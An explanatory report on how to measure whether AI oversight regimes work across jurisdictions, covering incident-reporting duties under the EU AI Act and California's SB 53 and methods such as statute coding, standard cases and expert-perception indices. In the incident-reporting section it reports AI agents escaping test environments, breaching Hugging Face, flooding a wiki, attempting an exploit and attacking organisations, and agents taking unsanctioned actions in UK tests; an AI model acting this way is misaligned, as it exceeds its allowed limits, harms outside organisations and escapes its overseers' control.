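# Measuring whether AI oversight regimes work across countries

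## Deciding what it means for AI oversight to work

AI oversight is the work that governments and public bodies do to supervise artificial intelligence and the companies that build, sell and use it. The European Union, South Korea and Japan have each passed a general law on AI. China regulates particular services and kinds of content, while the United States and the United Kingdom rely mostly on older laws and the agencies that already apply them. An oversight regime is the full set of laws, regulators, testing bodies and voluntary rules that a jurisdiction uses to oversee AI. A jurisdiction may be a country, a state such as California or a union such as the EU.

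Researchers compare these regimes mainly by reading documents. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) developed a method for scoring the official policies of eight jurisdictions. They state that it covers what a policy provides on paper and does not estimate how well the policy is enforced. Lawyers distinguish between the de jure position, which is what a legal text provides, and the de facto position, which is what regulators and companies do. The two can differ widely. As Prabhakar and colleagues point out, a statute can create a duty but leave its operation to later rules. Voluntary guidance can also describe good conduct in more detail than a binding law, yet carry no penalty for a company that ignores it.

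### From a written rule to a safety outcome

Five links connect a legal text to its effect on people. The written rule is a duty or a ban, in a law or in a voluntary code. Regulatory capacity is the staff, money, skills, legal powers and access to companies that a regulator can use. Enforcement activity consists of inspections, investigations, orders, fines and court cases. Compliance means that companies do what the rule requires of them, and the compliance rate is the share of those companies that do. The safety outcome is the harm, or the risk of harm, that AI systems cause.

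Researchers cannot observe most of these things directly, so they use indicators, which are measured quantities that serve as signs of them. The number of fines is an indicator of enforcement activity, and the number of technical staff at a regulator is an indicator of its capacity. A composite index combines several weighted indicators into a single score. An indicator is valid if it measures what its users say it measures, and many plausible indicators are not valid. For example, a low number of fines may mean that companies obey the law, that the regulator is idle, or that the law provides for no fines.

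A regime can be strong at one link and weak at the next. Even where the regulator is weak, companies may behave safely because they fear lawsuits or losing customers, which makes it hard to credit a good outcome to the regime.

### One duty followed through the chain

Many regimes aim to have companies tell the authorities when an AI system causes serious harm. The most detailed test of such a duty so far is under way in the EU, where the AI Act, a general AI law, places it on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are the most powerful of the models that can do many different tasks and that other companies build into their own products.

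Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, explains that Article 55 requires these providers to track serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for such models. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act does not mention near misses, in which an AI system does something dangerous but no such harm follows. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps providers show compliance, does mention them, but as a trigger for internal reassessment.

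At this link, a researcher can record whether the duty is binding, which companies it covers, what triggers a report, how long a company has to file it, and what happens if it doesn't. Recording only that a reporting duty exists would leave out most of this. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, also requires incident reports, but it defines its duties in terms of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU regime. Report totals from the EU and California would therefore count different things. Neither law requires companies to report near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold.

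The rule can also miss an event that falls outside its scope. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Act exempts models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Lawyers argued that this exemption puts testing outside the Act, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). But people familiar with the Commission's plans said the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Stanciuc's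 *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). No court has ruled on the question.

The duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes these powers, which let the Commission evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a year, the EU would have scored well on the written rule even though it had no means of punishing a breach. Legal powers are only part of regulatory capacity. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the means to check those claims. Useful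 indicators would be the number of staff able to examine a model, and whether they can see a company's logs or only its summary of them.

Enforcement actions can be dated and counted. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's breaches, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, while the Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, there were several requests, no publicly opened proceedings against either company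 and no fines. The AI Office has acted quickly for a regulator whose power is four months old, but its actions do not yet show whether any company will change its conduct.

Compliance is hard to measure even for one company. Three incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public in 2026: the Hugging Face breach; the occupation of a dormant German-language wiki, where agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts; and the use of RubyGems, a public software registry, where outside security researchers say the agents tried to exploit a vulnerability. OpenAI said it could not confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026) reports that the company notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but filed no formal report on RubyGems or the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports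 that on 7 September a Commission spokesperson, answering questions about the wiki, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Hennis took this to mean a report on the wiki. The two accounts are consistent if the spokesperson meant the Hugging Face report, but nothing public confirms that.

If all three events were serious incidents in the legal sense, OpenAI reported one of them according to Euractiv and two according to Hennis. If only the Hugging Face breach qualified, OpenAI reported every incident it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that breach reportable and warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI's reporting rate therefore depends on which events legally count as serious incidents and how many of them it reported, and both are disputed. Outsiders brought the RubyGems case to light, so a rate that a regulator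 calculated from its own files would have left it out.

The last link is whether reporting makes anyone safer. It can if the provider fixes the fault, or if the regulator warns other companies in time. Evaluators could measure how often the same kind of failure recurs, how long a company takes to contain it, and how many outside organisations it reaches, and compare these figures with the amount of AI use. The RubyGems activity, in May 2026, and the wiki episode both came before the Hugging Face breach. Prompt reports might have led the AI Office to ask about containment before that larger breach, or might have changed nothing. A rise in reported incidents is also hard to interpret, since it can come from more harm, wider use or more honest reporting.

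Companies and public bodies sometimes disclose incidents voluntarily. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an account of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people nineteen times across ten runs of its own tests. The UK has no general AI statute, so a measure based only on written rules would miss this disclosure.

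### Where the main regimes stand in December 2026

The regimes differ in legal force, dates and available penalties. The table takes its EU dates from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. The descriptions of Japan, US federal policy and the UK follow Prabhakar and colleagues, whose account runs to 15 August 2026.

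| Regime | Main rules | Position in December 2026 | Penalties for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, as amended by Regulation 2026/1744 | Bans and duties for general-purpose models apply; duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 | For general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year on fines | Fines of up to 30 million won |
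| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | In force; works through guidance, information requests and public disclosure | No fines |
| China | Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services and content labels | In force, each for its own kind of service or content | Suspension of a service; penalties under existing data and security laws |
| United States, federal | Executive orders, existing agency powers and a voluntary risk framework | No comprehensive AI statute | Only under existing laws |
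| California | SB 53, for developers of frontier models | In force since January 2026 | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| United Kingdom | Existing sector regulators; AI Security Institute | No general AI statute; the institute tests models and cannot punish | Only under existing laws |

The table shows that some comparisons between countries would be misleading. For example, a count of AI fines in 2026 would be zero for Japan because its law has none, and could be zero for South Korea because its government chose to wait before imposing them. Neither figure would measure how companies behave.

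The EU's timetable needs similar care because it changed days before the duties on high-risk systems were due to start. These are systems whose failure could seriously affect health, safety or rights, such as software that sorts job applications. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026.

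Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, and then by August 2025. The European Parliament records that they missed both dates and had published only one standard by October 2026. An index that awards the EU points today for its high-risk rules therefore scores duties that no company yet has to meet. No compliance rate for those duties can exist before December 2027.

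### Stating the aim before the measure

Whether a regime works depends on its aims, and one law often has several. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the law as part of a package that guarantees safety and fundamental rights and strengthens uptake, investment and innovation. Anyone measuring success has to specify which aim they are tracking, because the same event can count as a success under one and a failure under another.

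Supporters of the Omnibus, for example, spoke of simplification and of protecting Europe's competitiveness. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only bought time. Someone who wants to protect job applicants from biased software can object to the Omnibus for the opposite reason, because it delays the Act's high-risk safeguards by another sixteen months. Lower compliance costs would be the right indicator for the supporters' aim, but the right indicator for protecting applicants would be the number of people whom such systems treat unfairly.

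Which incidents belong in the data also depends on the aim. A hiring system that discriminates in breach of EU law could meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, but it would fall outside the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses. Catastrophes are rare, so several quiet years could reflect either good oversight or luck. A regime that aims to prevent them therefore needs early indicators, such as safety test results, which should change before any harm occurs. Prabhakar and colleagues assess public benefit and responsible innovation separately, which is sensible because a generous research budget could hide weak protection in a single total.

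### Why AI is a hard case

In most regulated industries, a country can inspect the factories or license the sellers that supply its people, but most governments cannot do this with the developers of general-purpose AI. A few companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, which are used almost everywhere. Schwab and colleagues use the term "AI middle-powers" for other countries and unions that are influential as markets or rule-makers, and say that they must govern models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. Across the twenty they mapped, including the EU, only a minority of provisions are in binding law, and none outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

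A jurisdiction's safety outcomes can depend on other jurisdictions' rules. If a Californian company changes a model to satisfy SB 53, users in Brazil may benefit without any Brazilian rule having worked. How far rules have effects abroad is disputed. Schwab and colleagues review an argument that AI compliance is divisible: a company can sell the same model everywhere, but give European customers full documentation and others the minimum. Iradukunda argues instead that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so customising it for each market would cost too much and the Code becomes a global baseline for the companies that signed it. Both may be right about different duties, since documentation rules probably affect only local customers, while a rule that forces a change in training affects every user of the model. A comparison of countries needs to separate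 these two kinds of rule before it treats the countries as independent cases.

Compliance rates are also hard to interpret when a duty covers few companies. If it covers ten, one lapse moves the rate by ten percentage points, and a merger or a new entrant can move it without any change in conduct. For duties on the most powerful models, a file on each company will often be more informative than a percentage. Duties on businesses that use AI, such as banks and employers, cover far more firms, so a rate can be informative there. Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power rule-making whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that middle powers can achieve most by governing how companies deploy AI. If he is right, a fair test of oversight in Brazil or Kenya would focus first on banks, hospitals and employers there, and much less on what happens inside AI laboratories in San Francisco.

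## Turning rules and expert opinion into scores

After choosing an aim, an evaluator has to turn laws and opinions into numbers. Economists and political scientists have done this since the 1990s, mostly for company law, business regulation and the quality of government, using three main methods. In statute coding, researchers read legal texts and record whether each contains a particular rule. In the standard-case method, they describe one imaginary firm in detail and record what each country's law requires of it. Perception measures combine the opinions of experts, managers and households.

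### Coding statutes

The best-known example of statute coding is an index of shareholder rights by the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. They published it in 1998, in an article called "Law and Finance" that covered 49 countries. A country earned one point for each of these rules in its company law:

- Shareholders can vote by post.
- Companies cannot make shareholders deposit their shares before a general meeting, which would stop them from selling for some days.
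- Minority shareholders can win seats on the board through cumulative voting or proportional representation.
- Shareholders with 10% of the capital or less can challenge major decisions in court or make the company buy their shares.
- Existing shareholders have the first right to buy new shares, and only a shareholders' vote can waive it.
- Shareholders with 10% of the capital or less can call an extraordinary meeting.

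The total ranged from zero to six. Common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from English law, scored higher on average than civil-law countries, whose systems rest on codes in the French, German or Scandinavian tradition. Countries with higher scores also tended to have larger stock markets and companies with many small owners. More than a hundred published papers later used the index.

Spamann (2008), in *'Law and Finance' Revisited*, collected the legal data again for 46 of the 49 countries. Leading local lawyers answered a questionnaire, often with many rounds of follow-up questions, and Spamann checked their answers against statutes, court decisions and legal commentaries. Coders followed a 15-page protocol for difficult cases, and a 197-page appendix documented the law behind each score. The original team had collected the data without lawyers, had relied mainly on secondary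 sources such as an accounting firm's business guides, and had not documented the underlying law.

The recoding changed the scores of 33 of the 46 countries, and the correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.53. Spamann's *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), the published version, gives the same figures. The United States fell from five points, the highest score in the sample, to two, the lowest.

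Many of the errors were inconsistencies. Finland and the United States both let companies adopt cumulative voting in their charters, and neither made it the default, but only the United States received a point. Austria and Germany had almost identical provisions on shareholders' right to buy new shares, but only Austria received a point. Either score would have been defensible if the coders had given it to both countries in each pair. The definitions did not specify whether a default rule that companies could change would count, or how many exceptions a rule could have and still count.

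The corrections undid several well-known findings. Common-law countries no longer scored systematically higher, and the scores were no longer linked to dispersed ownership or stock market size. Another paper had found that emerging markets with weak shareholder rights suffered deeper currency falls in the 1997 Asian financial crisis, but that result also disappeared. The finding that countries with stronger investor rights allocate capital more efficiently held up about as well with the new scores.

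Some of the disagreement is about definitions. After seeing an early version of Spamann's work, three of the original economists and Simeon Djankov published a revised index in 2008. They accepted most of the corrections but redefined some items, and common-law countries again came out ahead. The index was again linked to stock market size, but not to dispersed ownership. Spamann objects that one revised item takes away a point only if the law expressly lets companies block shares before a meeting. A country keeps the point if its law allows blocking implicitly, by leaving companies free to write their own charters, so the item measures legal wording more than the protection shareholders have.

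An item such as "the law requires human oversight of AI" has the same weaknesses as the original definitions. One coder might count a duty that binds only public bodies, while another might require a duty on private companies. They could also disagree about a rule with broad exemptions, or one that companies can avoid by contract.

### Counting the steps in a standard case

A standard case removes some of this ambiguity because every coder answers the same practical question. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) used one to compare how hard it was to start a company in 85 countries in 1999. The case was an imaginary limited liability company that did ordinary industrial or commercial work in the country's largest city. It had domestic owners, rented its premises, did no foreign trade and had between five and fifty employees a month after opening. Its starting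 capital was ten times national income per head, or the legal minimum if that was higher.

The team collected the official requirements from government publications, development agencies and websites, checked them with the relevant agencies, and commissioned at least one report from a local law firm in each country. They worked with the law firm and officials to settle disagreements. A step counted only if the founder had to deal with an outside party, such as a registry, a notary or an auditor. A shareholders' meeting therefore did not count, and hiring a lawyer counted only where the law required one. In Bulgaria, the team counted collecting a certificate from the company registry and paying the fee at a bank as two steps.

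The study measured time as the official number of business days, assuming that the founder took steps simultaneously where possible and that neither the founder nor officials caused delays. Cost included official fees and legal charges but not bribes. The number of steps needed to start a business ranged from 2 in Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic, with an average of about 10. Official time averaged 47 business days, and cost averaged 47% of annual income per head.

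These figures describe the official route, which may differ from what companies do. In Georgia, that route took 13 steps and 69 business days and cost $375, but a founder could also pay a legal advisory firm $610 to finish in three business days. Djankov and colleagues recorded the 69 days because they wanted to describe official regulation. Someone who wanted to know how long Georgian founders waited would also need the three-day figure, or a survey of firms.

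The method grew into Doing Business, an annual World Bank report. Davis and Kruse (2007), in *Taking the Measure of Law*, trace its methods to a series of academic papers that included *The Regulation of Entry*, and to earlier work by the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, who had measured the red tape facing entrepreneurs in Peru. They describe how the World Bank team built its data:

1. The team and its academic advisers studied the laws on one business activity.
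2. They wrote a questionnaire for local experts such as lawyers, consultants and judges.
3. They specified the imaginary circumstances that the experts should assume.
4. They discussed the answers with the experts.
5. They reviewed the preliminary results and, where necessary, refined the questionnaire and collected more data.
6. Where possible, they varied the imaginary case to see whether the results held.

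The first report, *Doing Business in 2004*, covered five activities in 133 countries. Three editions later, the project covered ten activities in 175 countries. It eventually reached 190 economies before the World Bank ended it in 2021 after irregularities in the data.

Doing Business divided its data into two kinds. Legal indicators, such as those on investor protection, recorded what laws provided. "Time and motion" indicators counted the steps, days and costs needed to complete a transaction. For a few topics, including construction permits and contract disputes, the times came from actual practice. A country's overall rank did not show how much it depended on written rules and how much on practice.

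Results can also depend heavily on the hypothetical case. In the first report's contract dispute, the unpaid debt equalled half of annual income per head. The team later quadrupled the debt, according to Davis and Kruse, because it had become clear that creditors were unlikely to take such small debts to court, so the original case had measured a procedure that few of them would use.

Small reading errors can do just as much damage. Arruñada (2009), in *How Doing Business Jeopardizes Institutional Reform*, found one in the United States data, which were based on New York City. New York State required a new business to apply for a tax certificate at least 20 days before opening. The World Bank team read this as a requirement to register at some point in the 20 days before opening and counted the step as one day. Arruñada calculated that applying the project's method correctly would have moved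 the United States from between third and fifth place to between 57th and 60th in the 2007 ranking for starting a business.

Arruñada's larger objection is that the indicator measured the cost of registering a company but not the value of the register. A government could climb the ranking by registering companies faster, even if its records were so unreliable that no judge would accept them as evidence. AI oversight scores would have the same problem if fewer steps always meant a better score. A country that lets a company certify its own model in an afternoon would rank above one where an inspector tests it.

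A standard case for AI could describe a retailer with 200 employees that buys software from a foreign supplier to sort job applications. Coders would record which checks the supplier and the retailer must complete, how long these take, whether anyone outside the two companies reviews them, and how a rejected applicant can challenge the result. A coder assessing the EU in December 2026 would have to record that the AI Act's duties for such systems do not apply yet. Other cases could cover a chatbot that harms a user, or a developer whose model escapes from a test. Using several cases would be safer than relying on one, because each covers only the situation it describes.

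### Combining opinions

Laws and official procedures leave out much of what people experience. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators rely entirely on perceptions. The six indicators cover citizens' voice, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law and the control of corruption. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, combine 35 data sources covering 214 economies. Of these sources, 24 are expert assessments and 11 are surveys of firms or households. They use perceptions because people act on them, because corruption rarely leaves a paper trail, and because opinions can reveal a gap between law and practice. They also argue that a government cannot raise its score simply by passing the specific law that an index counts.

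The researchers assign each question to one of the six dimensions. If one source asks several questions about the same dimension, they average them, since the same analyst may have answered them all. They then apply a statistical method called an unobserved components model. It treats every source as an imperfect signal of something that nobody can observe directly, such as how well a country controls corruption:

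y(c,k) = α(k) + β(k) × [g(c) + ε(c,k)]

Here y(c,k) is the score that source k gives country c, and g(c) is the country's true level of governance. The source's error, ε(c,k), has an average of zero and a variance of σ²(k), which is larger for noisier sources. The terms α(k) and β(k) convert between scales, for instance when one source scores out of 6 and another out of 100. The model sets the world average of g to zero and its standard deviation to one.

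To estimate governance in a country, the researchers put every source on the common scale and take a weighted sum. The weight of each source is its precision, 1/σ²(k), divided by one plus the precisions of all the sources available for that country:

Estimate of g(c) = Σ w(k) × [y(c,k) − α(k)] / β(k), where w(k) = [1/σ²(k)] / [1 + Σ 1/σ²]

Noisy sources get less weight because their scores scatter more widely around the truth, so a high or low score from one of them is weaker evidence. Giving them the same weight as precise sources would make the combined estimate less accurate. Suppose that two sources cover a country, with invented values for the scales and errors:

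| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 7 out of 10 | 40 out of 100 |
| α and β | 5 and 2 | 50 and 20 |
| Score on the common scale | (7 − 5) / 2 = 1.0 | (40 − 50) / 20 = −0.5 |
| Error variance σ² | 0.25 | 1 |
| Precision 1/σ² | 4 | 1 |
| Weight | 4 / (1 + 5) = 0.67 | 1 / (1 + 5) = 0.17 |

The estimate is 0.67 × 1.0 + 0.17 × (−0.5), or about 0.58, which is above the world average of zero. An equal-weight average would be 0.25. The weights add up to five sixths because the remaining sixth goes to the world average, which is the best guess for a country with no data.

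The standard deviation of the model's estimate is 1/√(1 + total precision), which here is 1/√6, or 0.41. The 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, from about −0.09 to 1.25. Because this range includes zero, the two sources are not enough to conclude that the country is better governed than average.

Kaufmann and Kraay advise readers to treat two countries as different only if their 90% ranges do not overlap. Across all years and indicators, 61% of pairs of countries pass this test, but only 0.2% of changes from one year to the next do, and 13% of changes between 1996 and 2023. A measure like this could therefore hardly show whether an AI law had worked in its first few years, even if it were accurate.

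### Copying, wealth and the reply to critics

The model assumes that the sources make independent errors. It estimates how noisy each source is largely from how closely it agrees with the others, so sources that copy one another look precise and receive too much weight. If a third source copied A in the example above, the model would treat it as another precise source, raise the estimate from 0.58 to 0.75 and narrow the 90% range to between 0.23 and 1.27. The country would then look significantly better than average, although the third source added no new information.

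Kaufmann and Kraay exclude sources that explicitly rely on others, such as Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. To check for hidden copying, they compared four commercial providers of country ratings with two surveys of business managers. If the commercial analysts were copying one another, their ratings should agree more with each other than with the managers' answers. For five of the six indicators, the analysts agreed with each other no more than with the managers, and agreement among the analysts had not grown since 2005. Kaufmann and Kraay call this evidence suggestive, because nobody can directly observe errors in the ratings and separate them from real agreement about governance.

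They also recalculated the indicators with equal weights. The two versions correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 in 2023. For four indicators, the equal-weight score fell outside the original 90% range in fewer than 5% of countries, but the share was 17% for rule of law and 24% for political stability. This is good evidence that the weights matter little for most countries. It is weaker evidence that sources don't copy each other, since an equal-weight average still counts a copied opinion twice.

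Critics have also suggested a halo effect, in which experts rate rich countries highly because they are rich. In *Worldwide Governance Indicators Project* (2007), Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi collected eleven criticisms from four papers and rejected them as conceptually wrong or unsupported by evidence. They have also reviewed the evidence for a halo effect and found it lacking. To the criticism that sources share data, they replied that close agreement may simply reflect accurate results, according to GSDRC's *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*, a summary of the 2007 paper.

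Agreement between sources does not by itself show that they are accurate. If managers and analysts both assumed that rich countries were well governed, their answers would agree, and the test for copying would not detect the shared bias. Adding more sources with the same bias would then narrow the published margin of error without making the estimate more accurate. Expert opinion on AI oversight would be especially vulnerable to shared bias, since few people have dealt with AI regulators in several countries and many would probably rely on the same reports about the EU's law.

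The World Bank changed how it calculates the Worldwide Governance Indicators in December 2025. The old method fixed the world average at zero every year, so scores would not have changed if all countries had improved equally. Kaufmann and Kraay had found little sign of such a worldwide trend. In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a revised model that lets the average change over time and adds a scale from 0 to 100, anchored to fixed benchmark countries. They still publish six indicators and no overall score. They warn that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence perceptions, and recommend using administrative records and audits alongside the indicators. Many countries are building AI oversight regimes at the same time, so a fixed world average would hide much of the relevant change.

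### When experts use a scale differently

The World Bank's model compares whole sources. One of those sources, the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg, applies a similar idea to individual experts. V-Dem asks several experts, ideally at least five, to rate the same feature of a country's politics, often on a scale from 0 to 4. A strict expert may reserve the top score for near-perfect courts, while a lenient one gives it to merely good courts. If strict experts rated one country and lenient ones another, a simple average would show a difference that did not exist.

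V-Dem's statisticians use an item response model, a technique that also appears in educational testing. Each country has an unobserved true level, z. Each expert j has personal thresholds, τ(j,k), that separate one score from the next, and a reliability, β(j), that reflects how closely the expert's ratings follow the true level:

Probability that expert j gives country c a score of k or less = Φ[τ(j,k) − β(j) × z(c)]

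Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in brackets into a probability. Suppose a country's true level is 1 and both experts have a reliability of 1. The strict expert's threshold for giving a 4 is 1.5, and the lenient expert's is 0.5. The strict expert will then give the country a 4 about 31% of the time, and the lenient expert about 69%. The model uses many ratings to estimate the thresholds, reliabilities and true levels together, with a range of uncertainty for each country.

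Expert scores can be compared across countries only if the ratings overlap. When experts rate just their own country, a low score could reflect either a strict expert or a badly governed country. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate several countries. It also uses anchoring vignettes, in which experts from different places rate short descriptions of the same imaginary countries. If one expert gives a vignette a 2 and another gives it a 3, the difference must come from how they use the scale.

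An expert survey on AI oversight could copy this design with a vignette about a regulator that has strong powers but four technical staff and has never inspected a company. Vignettes cannot correct a mistaken belief that experts share about a particular regulator. Even if the experts all used the scale in the same way, the model would treat that belief as agreement.

### Coding AI law

Statute coding is the most developed of these methods for AI. Schwab and colleagues used it to map twenty AI middle powers. They read primary legal texts, policy documents and proposals not yet enacted, and coded individual provisions (single duties, bans or powers) rather than whole laws or strategies. These provisions covered risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Specialists then helped check the findings for each jurisdiction. The dataset records the position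 on 30 July 2026, and the team publishes dated snapshots as it revises the data.

They also recorded when a rule was confirmed to be absent. A blank cell in a dataset can mean that a jurisdiction has no such rule or that nobody looked for one, and an index that scores both as zero will penalise countries whose laws are hard to find or translate. Recording an absence only after a search distinguishes the two cases.

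They found that 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas and eleven had some in all four, but only five had more than one provision in every area. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Four in five of the public bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Prohibitions dealt with what a person or company does with an AI system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do. A regulator that depends on bans on use can usually act only after someone has misused a model.

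The 22% figure is hard to interpret because its denominator includes voluntary guidance, national strategies and proposals. If a country has four binding provisions and four voluntary ones, half are binding. If its government then publishes guidance containing twelve more voluntary provisions, the share falls to 20% although the law has not changed. The number of binding provisions in each area would be a better basis for ranking countries, and the content of each provision would be better still.

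Broader trackers leave out this level of detail. Schwab and colleagues note that the Stanford AI Index, an annual report on AI trends, counts AI-related bills only in G20 states, which include eleven of their twenty jurisdictions. The OECD's AI Policy Navigator profiles 89 states but often records only which instruments exist and their status. Neither could show whether a particular duty applies to developers, banks or no one.

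Prabhakar and colleagues instead score the full portfolio of official AI laws, strategies, funding programmes and guidance in each of eight jurisdictions: China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. They argue that looking only at the best-known document can hide both strengths and gaps in the wider approach. In the United States, for example, a coder who searched only for a general AI statute would miss state laws and federal agencies' powers under existing law.

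Coders score each part of a portfolio against ordered anchors, which are written descriptions of what earns each level, and must cite the provision that supports each judgment. The researchers also record how they searched, what evidence was missing and which instruments they included, up to a cutoff of 15 August 2026. To guard against one form of the halo effect, they describe each jurisdiction's computing power, economy and AI workforce separately, so a country does not gain points for being rich or technically advanced.

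The researchers chose the eight jurisdictions to test the method on varied approaches, so the results cannot show how common each approach is worldwide. They say their scores do not estimate enforcement. The mapping by Schwab and colleagues records legal force, which is not evidence of compliance.

Counts of provisions are easier for others to reproduce than anchored scores, which rate a policy against written descriptions of each level. Anchored scores can reflect how clear or complete a rule is, but two careful readers may place the same policy at different levels, especially if the descriptions use words such as "adequate" or "comprehensive".

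### A procedure for coding AI law

A coding team should write its protocol before it reads the laws. The protocol defines each item and gives examples of provisions that do and do not count. For AI law, the protocol should specify how to treat exemptions, defaults that companies can change, duties that bind only public bodies, and older laws that cover AI without mentioning it. Spamann's experience suggests that most disputes will be about cases like these.

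The team then fixes a cutoff date and applies it to every jurisdiction. President Trump revoked the main federal order on AI safety, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025, so a US score from December 2024 would describe a different regime from one made in February 2025. A coder who relied on the original text of the EU's AI Act would miss the July 2026 postponement and record the high-risk duties as already in force.

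Next, coders divide each text into provisions and give each one its own row. The row should hold the article number, a link to the official text, the party that owes the duty, the trigger and the exemptions. Legal force and the date of application belong in separate columns. For incident reporting, part of such a dataset might look like this in December 2026:

| Provision | Text | Legal force | Position at the cutoff |
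|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents to the AI Office | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Report near misses to the AI Office | EU AI Act | None | Confirmed absent |
| Reassess risks internally after a near miss | EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Covers companies that signed |
| Report critical safety incidents | California, SB 53 | Binding | Applies since January 2026 |
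| Report near misses | California, SB 53 | None | Confirmed absent |

If the coders merged legal force into a single "incident reporting" score, the Code's detail on near misses might raise the EU's total and hide the fact that reporting them is not required. With separate columns, readers who care only about enforceable duties can drop the third row, and those studying voluntary practice can keep it.

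Two coders should then score the same texts without seeing each other's answers or any earlier scores. Earlier scores can influence coders. Spamann reports that in a previous project by Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin, local experts who received the original shareholder-rights scores and updated them pointed out only eight errors, far fewer than the recoding later found. He thinks they most likely interpreted the vague definitions in whatever way made the existing scores correct.

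The team should publish how often the coders agreed, adjusted for agreement by chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of items on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Suppose two coders classify 100 provisions as binding or voluntary. They agree that 15 are binding and 70 are voluntary. The first coder alone calls another 8 binding, and the second alone calls another 7 binding. They therefore agree on 85% of the provisions. Because both call most provisions voluntary, they would agree on about 65% by chance, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. Many researchers would consider that too low to rely on.

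A low kappa usually means that the protocol needs clearer definitions, so the team should calculate it for each item and revise the items that score low before coding the remaining countries. Spamann's recoding had a correlation of 0.98 with the original scores for the item on the percentage of shares needed to call a meeting, which has a number in its definition, but only 0.22 for the item on oppressed minorities, which was defined much more loosely.

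## Checking written rules against practice

Coders can agree on every provision of a law without knowing whether anyone follows it. Critics have long raised this objection to legal indices, and several research teams have tested it by comparing document-based scores with records of what happened. Written rules were a fair guide to practice in some countries and almost no guide in others.

### What companies report

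The best-known comparison of written rules with practice uses two World Bank sources. Doing Business gave the official time for a procedure, while the Enterprise Surveys ask owners and managers at a representative sample of companies in each economy how long it took them. *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compared the two sources in more than 100 countries for three transactions that both covered: getting an operating licence, getting a construction permit and importing goods.

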